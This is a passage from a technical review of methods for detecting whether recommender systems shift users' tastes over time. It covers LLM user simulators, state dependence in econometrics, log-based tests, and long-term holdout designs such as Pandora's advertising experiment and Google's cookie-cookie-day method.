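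Much of the validation concerns fixed tastes. Otero and Parapar (2026), in *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation*, turn each person's past ratings into a written profile and use a language model to judge which unrated films or books they would like. They test these judgments against other ratings by the same person. Bonin, Heuillet and Durand (2025), in *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs*, use a model to predict which of two slates a user would prefer. They compare the predictions with measures computed from logged behaviour and test them for consistency, for example whether a user predicted to prefer A to B and B to C is also predicted to prefer A to C. They recommend the method for choosing which candidates to test live. Neither check includes users whose tastes change in response to a policy.

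Other work compares simulated users with real experiments. *SimUSER* (2025) used 55 live tests of recommendation strategies and found that its simulated users predicted the average number of pages visited better than two earlier simulators did. *AgentA/B* (2025) reports that results from its simulated shoppers agreed with those of a human experiment on Amazon's website, but stresses that simulated shoppers don't replace real users. These tests are more demanding because the outcomes come from people using different systems. But they concern immediate behaviour, so a simulator could pass them even if its users never changed.

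Long logs let researchers check how behaviour develops. *Temporal-Aware User Behaviour Simulation with Large Language Models for Recommender Systems* (Wanyan, Hettiachchi and Ma, 2025) updates each simulated user's profile as new interactions arrive, and finds that this brings the simulation closer to actual behaviour. This is evidence that tracking how users change helps prediction. However, a model can track changes without identifying whether the recommender caused them, which it must do to predict the effect of a different recommender.

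*Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces OmniBehavior, the largest test of this kind, built from three months of activity by 200 users of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. The best of 11 language models scored 44.6 out of 100 at predicting what users did next, compared with 56.1 for human annotators on a sample of the tasks. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. Simulated users responded positively far too often, were too polite when dissatisfied and resembled one another too closely. A simulator with these faults would probably miss users' quiet loss of interest, which is one of the main changes a bad policy causes. The benchmark also gives every model the same recorded history, so it can't test how a simulated user's choices change the feed and how the feed then changes the user.

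Two recent simulators model users who change over long periods, but neither has a matching comparison with real people. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran up to 20,000 simulated shoppers through 15 rounds of recommendation, choice and retraining, and updated the shoppers' profiles every five rounds. Recommendations became increasingly concentrated on popular items with all four recommenders. Yang and colleagues did not calibrate the shoppers against real interactions and ran each configuration only once, so they advise against using the size of the effect as an estimate for real services. In *E2Sim*, Gong, Yin and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 days of everyday life with changing goals and interests. Their evaluator judged more of the storylines meaningful than those from four simpler methods, but a coherent storyline can still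 be a poor prediction of how someone changes.

Designers can also set the rate of change by hand. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a survey of recommenders that act as agents, describes simulators that imitate drifting interests through an adjustable rate of forgetting. These simulators can test how a policy would cope with faster or slower drift, but they can't show how fast people's interests actually drift, because the designer chooses that rate.

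Research on persuasion has directly tested whether language models change their minds as people do, with discouraging results. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models with people who had read the same single argument, and every model's changes of belief agreed only slightly with the human ones. Models were more resistant to persuasion when asked to observe the person instead of playing them. In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) found that simulated participants in group discussions converged on one opinion much more than real ones did. Training the models on human discussions reduced the gap, but differences in how opinions changed remained. An argument or a discussion is a much shorter influence than a year of recommendations, so these results don't settle how well models would predict change over that longer period. But they are a reason not to assume a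 model that predicts people's choices can also predict how those choices will change them.

To validate a simulator for induced shift, a firm would need to randomly assign real users to different policies for months. The evaluator would fit the simulator to one group's log, simulate the other group's policy, and compare the predicted tastes with that other group's real tastes at the end. *SimUSER* comes closest because it uses outcomes from live tests, but the number of pages people visited during a test doesn't show whether the test changed what they like.

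## Testing the logs for induced shift

Keeping users on different policies for months is expensive, so a firm will probably look first for signs of induced shift in the logs it already has. This is hard because the same log can come from users whom the policy has changed or from users who have always differed from one another and have not changed.

### A log from people who never change

We can build the second population from the worked example by making tastes permanent. In this population, 93.1% of users have always disliked documentaries (D) and click on a tenth of them. The other 6.9% have always liked documentaries and click on 60% of them. Everyone clicks on half of the sensational clips (S), and the logging policy still shows D at random a tenth of the time. In any single week, D gets a click rate of 0.134 and S gets 0.50, as in the original example. But with fixed tastes, a policy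 that always shows D would keep getting 0.134, so the standard estimators are right about it, and always showing S is the better policy.

Economists faced this problem in data on accidents and jobs. People who have been unemployed are more likely to be unemployed again, and Heckman's *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (1981) distinguishes two explanations. Unemployment may itself damage a person's later prospects, which he calls true state dependence. Or people may differ in lasting ways that surveys don't measure (heterogeneity), so past unemployment is only a sign that a person was already at risk. He calls the resulting pattern spurious state dependence. The difference matters to governments because a temporary fall in unemployment has lasting benefits only under the first explanation.

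Heckman illustrates the possibilities with urns. Each person repeatedly draws a ball from their own urn, and a red ball means the event happens. Under heterogeneity, the urns hold different mixtures that never change. Under state dependence, everyone starts with the same mixture, but drawing a red ball adds more red balls. In a third version, which resembles passive drift, the contents change at random regardless of what the person draws. In all three cases, someone who drew red last time is more likely to draw red next time than someone who did not.

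Persistence in behaviour is therefore poor evidence of induced shift. Among users in the fixed-taste twin who see documentaries two weeks in a row, those who click in the first week have a click rate of 0.254 in the second, compared with 0.116 for those who don't. The corresponding rates in the original example are 0.323 and 0.213, so a past click makes more difference in the twin, where nobody's tastes change.

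Heckman's remedy is to follow people long enough to give each a separate baseline. In his data on married women's employment, methods that mishandled unmeasured differences between the women greatly overstated the effect of past work. But such a baseline removes only differences that stay constant, and he found that the unmeasured differences tended to fade over time. The analyst also doesn't know what brought people to their state at the start of the record. In *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, Simonov, Dubé and colleagues found that mishandling this initial state can bias an estimate of state dependence by as much as a factor of 2 to 2.5, even with fairly long shopping records.

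Better modelling can't fully solve the problem. Kong, Dubé and Daljord (2024) prove in *Nonparametric Estimation of Demand with Switching Costs* that a record of choices alone can never rule out fixed tastes. Suppose a shopper buys the same coffee twice. To know whether the first purchase influenced the second, we would need to see what she would have bought the second time if she had started with another brand. We can't see that, so it is always possible that she would have bought the same coffee anyway.

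Recommendation logs have an important advantage over shopping records. A shopper chose the coffee she bought last week, whereas the policy selected the video a user was shown, often partly at random and with a recorded propensity. This makes it possible to test the effect of what people saw, even when the effect of what they chose cannot be tested.

### Other reasons for click rates to change

Passive drift and changes in the supply of items can both affect click rates. If the service buys a better documentary series, people will click on more documentaries even if their tastes haven't changed. *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems* (2025) describes drift in recommender data as a mixture of user behaviour, changes to the system and outside events, and notes that analysts usually don't know when natural changes occur or how large they are.

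A change in a log is therefore not necessarily a change in people. *Continual Low-Rank Adapters for LLM-based Generative Recommender Systems* (2025) divides a log into consecutive blocks and trains a classifier to tell which block a user's history came from. Its drift score is 2 × (AUC − 0.5), where AUC is the probability that the classifier correctly orders a random pair of histories, one from each block. The score is zero if the blocks are indistinguishable and one if they are completely separable. It reached 0.457 between the first and last blocks, which the paper presents as confirmation that users' preferences evolved. But the classifier could also have told the blocks apart because the products on sale had changed or different people had joined.

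A drift score can also miss induced shift. It would be zero in the worked example, because the logging policy had finished changing the mix of users before the log began.

Click rates can also rise because the system has learned more about its users, as Luo and colleagues believe happened after the bedtime campaign in China. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) uses simulated users to track how the share of videos on each user's assigned topic changes over the study. These users have no tastes for the feed to shift, so the audit can measure how the feed adapts to an unchanging audience.

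Even a small change to personalization can invalidate an analysis that used to work. If a recommender ignores users' ages, an analyst estimating the effect of a recommendation can ignore age too, because it doesn't influence who sees what. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025) shows that once the system starts to personalize on a fact it used to ignore, the analyst must account for that fact, even when evaluating a new policy that won't use it.

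Dissatisfied users also leave. If people who dislike documentaries leave sooner, the remaining users will click on documentaries at a higher average rate, even though nobody's tastes have changed. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because it makes groups comparable only at the moment of assignment. *Bounds On Treatment Effects On Transitions* (2017) shows that even a randomized experiment therefore generally gives only a range, often a wide one, for later effects among those who remain.

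### Last week's random item

The best test available in an ordinary log compares users by what they happened to see earlier. It needs user IDs, random variation in what the policy showed, and enough users who saw each item. *A Causal View for Item-level Effect of Recommendation on User Preference* (Cai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) studies how individual recommended items affect preferences, rather than how a whole recommender does.

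Suppose we again follow 29,000 users for two weeks in the worked example, this time looking at everyone who sees a documentary in the second week.

| Item in the first week | Users shown D in the second week | Clicks if users shift | Clicks if tastes are fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 290 | 66 (0.228) | 39 (0.134) |
| S | 2,610 | 324 (0.124) | 351 (0.134) |

If recommendations shift users' tastes, showing a documentary last week raises this week's click rate on documentaries by 0.103, about four standard errors. Last week's item makes no difference if tastes are fixed. Passive drift and changes in supply affect click rates equally whether or not last week's item was a documentary, so they don't normally create a gap. Departures could create one, but they can be counted in the log. To produce this gap with fixed tastes, about four-fifths of the users who dislike documentaries would have to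 leave after seeing one.

A short-lived reaction could also produce a false positive. Someone who watched the first part of a documentary series last week may click on the second part this week without having gained any wider taste for documentaries. Testing at longer delays helps to distinguish this reaction from a change in taste. In the worked example, the gap falls to 0.073 after two weeks and 0.037 after four, so it should still be detectable in a large log after interest in a particular series has passed.

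This test fails if the service targets users by taste and the logs don't record it, and so does a learned user model. Suppose tastes are fixed and only 1.6% of users like documentaries, but the service knows who they are. It shows them D in 43% of weeks, compared with 9.5% for everyone else. Documentaries would still make up a tenth of the items shown and get a click rate of 0.134. This week's click rate on D would be 0.225 among users who saw D last week and 0.122 among those who saw S. These figures are almost the same as in the population whose tastes shift.

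With recorded propensities, the analyst can solve this problem by comparing users who had the same chance of seeing D last week and using importance weights to correct for who sees D this week. If the propensities are missing, the analyst can check whether last week's item predicts this week's. In the hidden-targeting example, users who saw D last week see it again 11.8% of the time, while the others see it 9.8% of the time. Under the random policy, both figures would be 10%.

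### A sudden change of policy

Many logs contain little randomness, but most services have changed their policy abruptly at some point. Suppose the service in the worked example starts showing S and D equally often. If users' tastes are fixed, the click rate on D stays at 0.134. If their tastes shift, it rises to 0.176 after one week, 0.248 after four and 0.295 after twelve. Induced shift should appear as a gradual change in the response to the same item after an abrupt change in exposure.

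This test requires the exact date of the change and a similar supply of items before and after it. Personalization can easily make its result misleading, because a system that has just started showing more documentaries is also learning whom to show them to. The firm can reduce this problem by measuring responses only in a small share of traffic where it still picks items at random. The firm also has to account for anything else that happened around the same date.

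When a launch reaches different countries on different dates, the countries still waiting can be used to estimate what would have happened without it. This comparison can mislead if the firm launched first where engagement had been falling, because engagement there might have recovered anyway. *Causal Inference under Dynamic Selection and Latent Heterogeneity* (2026) studies such staggered launches. It allows current outcomes to depend on past ones and people to differ in unrecorded ways, so that the analyst can separate the effect of a launch from the tendency of outcomes to persist.

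Records of old A/B tests are better still, because the data for both groups cover the same dates. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, describe a Microsoft test that replaced a link to Outlook.com with a button that opened the Mail app. The button got 28% more clicks than the old link, but the difference shrank quickly from day to day, apparently as confused users learned what the button did. The paper's method estimates such learning from how the difference between the groups changes over time. It can mistake a seasonal change in the treatment's effect for learning, although the researchers consider serious errors of this kind rare. In a test of a recommender, the difference could also change because the system was learning about the users, and separating the two kinds of learning requires a specially designed experiment.

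### New users and long-standing ones

Comparing new users with long-standing ones is easy because it requires only their joining dates. If everyone arrives neutral and the logging policy habituates them, the click rate on D falls from 0.60 among new users to 0.134 among long-standing ones.

Departures alone can produce a similar pattern. Suppose tastes are fixed and half of all newcomers like documentaries. Because the service mostly shows S, 10% of the people who like documentaries leave each week, compared with 2% of the others. The click rate on D is then 0.35 among newcomers and 0.149 among users who have stayed for 26 weeks. Sadeghi and colleagues warn of the same problem in experiments, where the users with the most days of exposure are probably the most engaged.

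The solution is to compare users with themselves in their first weeks. In the example with departures, users who stayed for 26 weeks already had a click rate of 0.149 when they joined. If induced shift were responsible, their early rate would have been much higher. This comparison removes differences between those who stayed and those who left, and between people who joined in different years. It doesn't rule out passive drift, since users also age five years during five years on the service.

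### Accidents that change what people consume

Outside events sometimes change what people consume for reasons unrelated to their tastes. In *Identifying State Dependence in Brand Choice*, Seiler and Levine used hurricanes as such events. Before a storm, demand for bottled water rises sharply, shops run out of some brands, and households buy brands they wouldn't normally choose. If buying a brand creates loyalty to it, some of these households should keep buying the new one. But purchases returned to their earlier pattern immediately after the hurricane, and Seiler and Levine could not reject the hypothesis that past purchases have no effect.

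Seiler and Levine also applied the more common method, a choice model that relies on price changes, to data on the same product and found a positive effect. They trust the hurricane result more because it requires fewer assumptions and because shortages are less likely to be related to people's tastes. The hurricane result is good evidence that one or two purchases of water don't create brand loyalty, but it is much weaker evidence about the effect of a year of recommendations.

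For a video service, a similar accident might be a rights dispute that removes one kind of programme. Such an accident is most informative when it moves users away from the state in which the old policy keeps them. If the service in the worked example lost all its documentaries for two weeks, their click rate on returning would fall only from 0.134 to 0.117, because nearly everyone is habituated already. If it lost all its sensational clips and showed only documentaries, the rate would be 0.302 after two weeks.

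Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give conditions under which a platform's effect on its users can be identified even if the platform never randomizes. They treat the platform and its users as a dynamical system. Outside events must disturb what people consume, and the platform must respond suitably to those disturbances. Their model also assumes that each step depends only on the one before. A hidden taste that builds up over months would violate this assumption unless the behaviour recorded at the previous step fully captured it.

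### How much hidden selection would it take?

When the log has no usable randomness, the analyst can still work out how strong any hidden selection would have to be to explain the result. In the secret targeting example above, the service had to show D about 4.5 times as often to people who liked it for fixed tastes to produce the gap of 0.10. Showing it only twice as often, with the same overall share and click rate, would have produced a gap of 0.03. Engineers who know what information the system used can judge whether a factor of 4.5 is plausible. If people's tastes varied more, less selection would be needed to create the same gap.

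A more formal approach finds the full range of effects consistent with the data. *Average and Quantile Effects in Nonseparable Panel Models* (2009) derives such bounds for the average effect of a past yes-or-no outcome on the present one. Kong, Dubé and Daljord derive them for repeated choices among brands. Without further assumptions, the range always includes zero, so they add some, including one about past prices. A discount last week changes what people bought last week. If it doesn't directly influence today's choice, then any difference in what shoppers choose today, when they face the same prices now but faced different ones last week, must come from their earlier purchases.

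With their added assumptions, Kong, Dubé and Daljord find that habitual loyalty accounts for between 10.8% and 72.2% of choices across the product categories they studied. This range is wide, but it probably reflects the evidence better than the single figure from a conventional model. It also depends on the assumptions, and old discounts can affect today's choice directly if, for example, people stocked up. Randomly chosen recommendations suit this role better than prices because the firm knows they were chosen at random.

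### The Pandora experiment

The most direct way to check log-based methods is to run them on data for which an experiment has already supplied the answer. Pandora, an American internet radio service, ran such an experiment from June 2014 to April 2016. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for almost 35 million listeners, who each stayed in the same group for 21 months.

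Pandora assigned 1% of listeners to each of nine advertising schedules, which combined three, four or six breaks an hour with one advertisement per break, two per break, or one and two alternately. A further 10% of listeners formed a control group with the usual schedule of four breaks an hour and an average of 1.5 advertisements per break. Pandora also assigned new listeners to the groups at random as they joined. Because the experiment covered only mobile apps and many slots went unfilled, the average number of advertisements listeners actually heard ranged from 2.7 to 5.0 an hour.

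Each additional advertisement per hour reduced listening time in the final month by 2.08% and the number of active days by 1.91%. These effects grew throughout the first year and mostly levelled off after 12 to 15 months. A 1% increase in advertising reduced listening hours by about 0.02% at first and 0.07% by the end. Summarizing the result, Sigerson and colleagues say the effects after a year could be more than double those at two months. Goli and colleagues warn that a test of a month or two could have understated the long-run effect by a factor of three.

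This is strong evidence that living with a policy changes how people respond to it. It doesn't show exactly what changed, though it might have been listeners' habits or their opinion of the service. Only about 18% of the lost listening came from people listening for less time on active days, while 42% came from people listening on fewer days and 40% from people who didn't listen at all in the final month. An analysis restricted to active listeners would have missed that 40%. *Personalized Versioning* (Goli, Reiley and Zhang, 2023) describes a later Pandora experiment with over seven million users, which also took more than a year to show the full effect on listening.

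Goli and colleagues then tried to estimate the effect without the experiment, using records from the 18 million listeners in the control group. These listeners heard different amounts of advertising because advertiser demand varied by age, place and time. The table gives the estimated effect of one more advertisement per hour.

| Method | Listening hours | Active days |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment, all listeners | −2.08% | −1.91% |
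| Comparison across listeners | −3.46% | −1.10% |
| The same, adjusted for earlier listening, age and postcode | −6.25% | −4.22% |
| Differences in advertisers' demand by age and region | −11.51% | −8.85% |
| Experiment, listeners active before it began | −2.34% | −2.12% |
| The same people before and after, without the experiment | −6.63% | −2.36% |

Adjusting for more differences between listeners made the estimates less accurate. The instrument based on advertisers' demand passed the usual test of strength but gave the least accurate estimates. Following the same people over time gave a nearly correct estimate for active days but overstated the effect on hours by almost a factor of three. Goli and colleagues had also given that method an advantage by using the experiment to choose the 20-month interval, because they would not have known from the log alone how long to wait.

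They suspect that limits on repetition caused much of the error. Advertisers limit how often one person hears the same advertisement, so people who listen for many hours run out of advertisements and then hear fewer per hour. In the log, this looks as though advertising reduces listening.

Some estimates even had the wrong sign. In the experiment, each extra advertisement per hour raised the share of listeners with a paid, ad-free subscription by 0.14 percentage points. Estimates from the control group's records instead showed a fall of 0.10 points, or 0.14 points after adjustment. This false result was plausible, since annoyed listeners might never grow attached enough to pay. Breaks with two advertisements also reduced listening, but a simple comparison implied that they increased it.

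These failures are a serious warning about logs without recorded randomness, but they are not evidence against testing last week's random item. Advertising within the control group varied for commercial reasons, and Goli and colleagues had no propensities to correct for this. Workshop participants whom Sigerson and colleagues consulted had a similar worry about media platforms generally, that people with more free time use a service more both now and later, and that it may never be possible to remove this confounding completely.

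### What a null result allows one to say

A firm that finds no sign of induced shift may want to assume there is none, since that would help it estimate long-term effects. *The Informativeness of Combined Experimental and Observational Data under Dynamic Selection* (2024) proves that ruling out state dependence, together with three other conditions, is enough to determine a long-term effect exactly. But it warns that assuming no state dependence may be too strong, citing a study of Norwegian tax reforms in which state dependence limited the first-year response to a third of the full effect.

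A null result is often compatible with changes large enough to reverse a launch decision. Suppose last week's item makes no observed difference in a two-week log of 29,000 users. The 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about −0.04 to 0.04. Users who shifted at 40% of the rates in the worked example would produce a gap of 0.04, so the result can't rule out shifts at those rates. With such shifts, always D would still overtake always S in week 19 and eventually reach 0.60. At a hundredth of the original rates, the gap would be 0.001, and the log would need nearly 50 million users for the gap to be twice its standard error.

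The test can't detect an irreversible change that was complete before the log began, however much data the log contains. Suppose habituated users never return to neutral and everyone was already habituated when the log began. Last week's item then has no effect on anyone, so the test finds nothing, although the policy changed every user. Only records from before the change, or from newcomers, could reveal it.

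Spotify ran an experiment that randomly varied users' exposure to personalized podcast recommendations, and *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) follows those users for about two and a half months afterward. The large effects on listening shrank quickly, and some disappeared. The paper reasonably concludes that short-term exposure did not change long-term listening. However, Spotify briefly removed the podcast shelf from the app during that period and later promoted podcasts to everyone, which may have made small lasting differences harder to detect. The finding also does not show what years of such recommendations would do.

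A defensible report of a null result therefore specifies the exposure, the delay, the users and the largest effect the data can't rule out. For the log of 29,000 users, the report would be that, among people the logging policy had already shaped, exposure to one documentary changed the click rate on documentaries a week later by no more than about four percentage points.

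## Designing a long-term holdout

A firm can at best use a two-week log to estimate how one extra documentary affects people who have spent years watching sensational clips. To learn what a year of documentaries does, it has to show some people documentaries for a year. In a long-term holdout, the firm keeps a random group of users on a different policy from everyone else for months or years. What the holdout estimates depends on who joins the group and what its members see afterwards.

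### Randomizing people instead of items

The logging policy in the worked example picks documentaries at random a tenth of the time. With a million users, it shows 100,000 documentaries a week, but each user has only a 10⁻⁸ chance of seeing eight in a row, so the expected number of such users is 0.01. If the firm instead moves 1% of users to a policy that always shows documentaries, that group sees only 10,000 a week, but after eight weeks all 10,000 users have seen eight in a row.

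A long-term holdout works because it makes one random draw per person, while the log makes a new draw for each user every week. In the log, the importance weight of an unbroken run of documentaries grows tenfold with each extra week. Each user has a 0.01 probability of being placed in the holdout, so a member's history has a weight of 100 whether it covers a week or a year. Since all members have the same weight, the evaluator can average their responses. In the thirteenth week, the 10,000 members would have a click rate of 0.568, with a standard error of 0.005. The evaluator doesn't need to record anyone's tastes or assume how they change.

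A holdout evaluates only the policy it runs, while one exploratory log can be used to evaluate hundreds of candidate policies. A holdout is also slow. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* observes that firms usually keep a product update for months or more than a year but test it for days or weeks. The industry experts whom Sigerson and colleagues consulted said that a test typically lasts between three days and three months. The experts knew of at least seven platforms that had run some tests of a single feature for three months or longer.

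### What each design estimates

The most straightforward design is a permanent holdout. Facebook has run one since 2013. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) uses it to study how people value the service with and without advertising. At the time of the paper's survey in 2022, 0.5% of Facebook's 2.9 billion users, or about 14.5 million people, were in the holdout group and saw almost no advertisements. Facebook maintains the group to check that its systems are working as expected, and members don't know they belong to it.

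This holdout compares the usual amount of advertising with almost none. It has no group with half the usual amount, so it can't show what a moderate cut would do. Pandora's experiment could, because it had nine advertising schedules. A firm that wants to choose the level of a treatment, and not just whether to use it, needs several persistent arms.

Facebook assigns people to the group when they open an account, so it is an arm of new users as well as a permanent holdout, and its members have never been exposed to the usual policy on Facebook. If the firm had assigned existing users instead, the first months would have measured how people recover from the advertising they had already seen. In the notation of the worked example, an arm of existing users estimates V(t; π, b) and an arm of new users estimates V(t; π, n). At first, always D gets 0.33 fewer clicks a week than the logging policy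 among existing users, but 0.09 more among new users who arrive neutral. Both differences eventually settle at 0.137.

A cumulative holdback estimates the combined effect of a sequence of changes by keeping one group on an old version of the product while everyone else receives each new launch. Sigerson and colleagues write a user's outcome at time t as Y(Z₁, Z₂, …, Zₜ), where each Z is the treatment in one period, because the latest version alone doesn't determine it. The combined effect can hide a bad launch. Suppose a service that always shows sensational clips (S) holds back 1% of users and moves everyone else to an even mix of S and D. After 26 weeks, it moves them to always D. At the end of the year, the main group is ahead of the holdback by 0.10 clicks a week, but this result doesn't reveal that the even mix had left the main group 0.10 clicks behind. To separate the effects of the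 two launches, the service would have to keep another small group on the even mix.

Another design ends with a period in which both groups receive the same system. Experimenters call this an A/A test, whereas an A/B test compares two systems. Hohnhold and colleagues use the A/A test because any remaining difference between the groups must come from what they experienced earlier. They also run one beforehand to check that the groups start out alike.

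The measured difference depends on the choice of common system. The table gives this difference for each design in the worked example, after one group has spent 12 weeks on always D and the other 12 weeks on the logging policy.

| Design | Difference in clicks per user in the thirteenth week |
|---|---|
| Existing users, each group staying on its own policy | 0.105 |
| New users, each group staying on its own policy | 0.136 |
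| Existing users, both groups now on always D | 0.434 |
| Existing users, both groups now on the logging policy | 0.043 |
| Existing users, both groups now on always S | 0 |

The last three rows describe the same change in the same people. If the firm shows both groups only sensational clips, it finds no difference, because neutral and habituated users click on those equally often. So the common system has to include the items to which people's responses may have changed. The firm also has to measure promptly, because under the logging policy the difference shrinks by 29% a week as the documentary group becomes habituated again.

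### Google's cookie-cookie-day design

Measuring the change in users after the treatment means waiting for it to end, which can take several months. Google's search advertising team wanted to track the change during the treatment. Following the difference between the two groups of an A/B test didn't work, because that difference combines any change in the users with the immediate effect of the new system, which can move with the season or with updates to other parts of the search page. Hohnhold and colleagues found it basically impossible to correct for these movements with a model, because they could easily be larger than the change in the users.

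Google's solution was to add a second group that receives the new system. The usual unit of a Google experiment is a cookie, a small identifier stored in a browser. One group of cookies stays on the new system throughout. Google draws the other group at random from a large pool each day and returns its cookies to the old system the next day. On any given day, both groups see the same system, but the first has used it for weeks while the second has used the old system almost the whole time. The difference between the groups is user learning, the part of the effect that comes from lasting change in the users. The method is called "cookie-cookie-day" because it compares a group fixed by cookie with a group drawn by cookie and day.

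We can run the same design on the worked example, using weeks instead of days. The fixed group stays on the always-D policy, and each week we draw a fresh group from users on the logging policy. We calculated the differences in the last two columns before rounding.

| Weeks already spent on always D | Click rate, fixed group | Click rate, fresh group | User learning | Total effect against the logging policy |
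|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0 | −0.329 |
| 4 | 0.409 | 0.134 | 0.275 | −0.054 |
| 8 | 0.522 | 0.134 | 0.387 | 0.058 |
| 12 | 0.568 | 0.134 | 0.434 | 0.105 |

User learning here follows an exponential curve,

U(t) = α × (1 − e^(−βt)),

where α is the eventual amount of learning and β is the learning rate. In the example, α is 0.466 and β is 0.223 a week, because a fifth of the remaining habituated users return to neutral each week and e^(−0.223) is 0.8.

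The curve can be used to estimate the eventual effect before learning is complete. Users learn 0.275 in the first four weeks and another 0.113 in the next four, which is 41% as much. If each later four-week period adds 41% of the previous amount, the total approaches 0.275 / (1 − 0.41), or 0.466. Adding the fresh group's 0.134 gives the correct long-run level of 0.60. With 10,000 users in each group, this estimate has a standard error of about 0.02, which is small enough to show clearly after eight weeks that always D is better than always S. The OPEN method couldn't determine which was better from a log of 29 million users.

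This calculation is accurate only if the assumed curve is. In the example the curve is exact, but a real population might have some users who change within days and others who take a year. Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the number or ranking of Google's search advertisements. Exponential curves with a single shared learning rate fitted the resulting changes in users' willingness to click reasonably well. With a shared rate, a new study has to estimate only the height of its curve. These curves describe whole groups, so they don't show how any individual changed.

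#### What Google found and did

In *Focusing on the Long-term*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) call a fall in users' inclination to click on ads "ads blindness" and a rise "ads sightedness". They conclude that both depend on the quality of the ads people have already seen or clicked, including the relevance of the ad and the usefulness of the page it leads to.

This pattern also supports the method. If the measured changes came from some peculiarity of browsers that keep their cookies for months, there would be little reason for them to follow ad quality, as Hohnhold and colleagues point out. They also checked that larger changes in treatment produced larger effects, and that the method showed no effect where none should exist. The effects of changes to page design were much harder to explain, so ad quality doesn't explain everything that changes users.

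The studies influenced two decisions at Google. In 2011, the company changed the auction that selects and orders search ads to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. According to Hohnhold and colleagues, the mobile cut was good for both users and the business. They add that short A/B tests might support the idea that more ads bring in more money, but that it is misguided in the long run. Outsiders can't easily check the effect on the business, but Google had little obvious reason to halve its mobile search ads on weak evidence.

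#### Running the design without a huge pool

If the firm puts the same users in the fresh group too often, they begin to learn as well, and the comparison understates user learning. In the worked example, putting each user on always D for one week in five would eventually raise the fresh group's click rate from 0.134 to 0.203. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) describes how LinkedIn adapted the design to member accounts. Members of LinkedIn's random group received the treatment only 0.42% of the time. At that frequency, the fresh group's click rate in the example would be 0.136, so the error would be negligible.

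A firm that can't draw a new set of users every day can set aside several reserve groups and move them to the new system one after another. Sadeghi and colleagues describe the smallest version, with three groups and two periods. The first group stays on the old system, the second uses the new one throughout, and the third switches in the second period. User learning is the second group's average minus the third group's average in the second period. Each later reading needs another reserve group, so 12 weekly readings with 10,000 users per group would require 120,000 people in reserve.

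This is why Sadeghi and colleagues prefer to look first for user learning in data from an ordinary A/B test, which needs no special groups and gives more statistical power. They recommend the staggered design when the treatment's immediate effect may vary strongly with the season and the team can accept a larger, more complicated experiment.

### When the system learns about the user

Both a post-period comparison and the cookie-cookie-day design assume that two groups on the same system see comparable things. A personalized system breaks this assumption because its profile of each user also reflects that user's past. Munro, Jones and colleagues (2023) prove in *Causal Estimation of User Learning in Personalized Systems* that the cookie-cookie-day estimate of user learning is biased in this case.

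Suppose comedy fans always watch 20% of the comedies a film service recommends to them and 10% of the thrillers. The service has always recommended thrillers to everyone, and now it tests a page where viewers can rate trailers. After a few weeks, the ratings show who likes comedies, and the service recommends comedies to them. Comedy fans in the fixed group therefore watch 20% of their recommendations. Those in the fresh group are seeing the page for the first time, so they still get thrillers and watch 10%. An analyst comparing the two groups would attribute the whole difference of ten percentage points to user learning, although no user has changed.

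To separate the two kinds of learning, we have to keep track of two pasts. Let Y(x, y, z) be the average response when users see system x today, have lived with system y, and receive recommendations from a profile that the service built under system z. If A is the old system and B the new one, the total effect has three parts:

- the direct effect, Y(B, A, A) − Y(A, A, A);
- user learning, Y(B, B, A) − Y(B, A, A);
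- the personalization effect, Y(B, B, B) − Y(B, B, A).

The cookie-cookie-day design compares Y(B, B, B) with Y(B, A, A). The difference is user learning plus the personalization effect, so as an estimate of user learning it is biased by exactly the personalization effect. In the film example, the direct effect and user learning are both zero, and the personalization effect is ten points.

Neither of the usual groups provides the missing quantity, Y(B, B, A), the response of people who have used the new system but whose profiles come from the old one. Suppose the ratings page had made comedy fans more open to thrillers, raising the share they watched to 13%. User learning would then be three points and the personalization effect seven, but the fixed and fresh groups would still have rates of 20% and 10%.

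Munro and colleagues therefore derive experiments that intervene in the personalization itself. A firm could do this by freezing profiles, switching them or sharing them among clusters of users, and each option has its own source of bias.

Freezing means the service stops updating some users' profiles at the start of the test. If it freezes both a fixed and a fresh group, a difference between them can't come from newer profiles. But freezing also changes what the fixed group experiences. Comedy fans might have grown fonder of comedies by watching more of them, but with a frozen profile the service keeps showing them thrillers. The experiment then measures what users learn from a product without up-to-date personalization, and the bias is the difference between that and what they would learn from the real product.

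Switching avoids this by letting the new system and its profiles run normally for months. Then, for one day, the service gives some long-term users recommendations from a profile of the old kind. In the film example, the comedy fans would get thrillers for a day and watch 13% of them, which is the missing quantity. The right profile is hard to choose because nobody knows what profile a person would have had after those months on the old system. The service can use the person's profile from before the test, which is out of date, or borrow one from a similar person in the control group. Any effect of using the wrong profile becomes part of the estimate of user learning.

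With clustering, the service builds one profile for a group of similar people. If 99 of them stay on the old system and one moves to the new one, that person's profile comes almost entirely from the old system, with about 1% of the data coming from their own behaviour. If the profile responds in proportion, about 1% of the personalization effect remains as bias. However, a shared profile makes everyone's recommendations less personal than usual, so users may learn something different from them.

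In simulations, the designs of Munro and colleagues recovered both effects. With further assumptions about the shape of the effects, the designs could also estimate long-term effects from a medium-length experiment. Simulations are good evidence that the logic is right, but they can't show how often a firm could intervene in a live personalization system without disrupting it in other ways.

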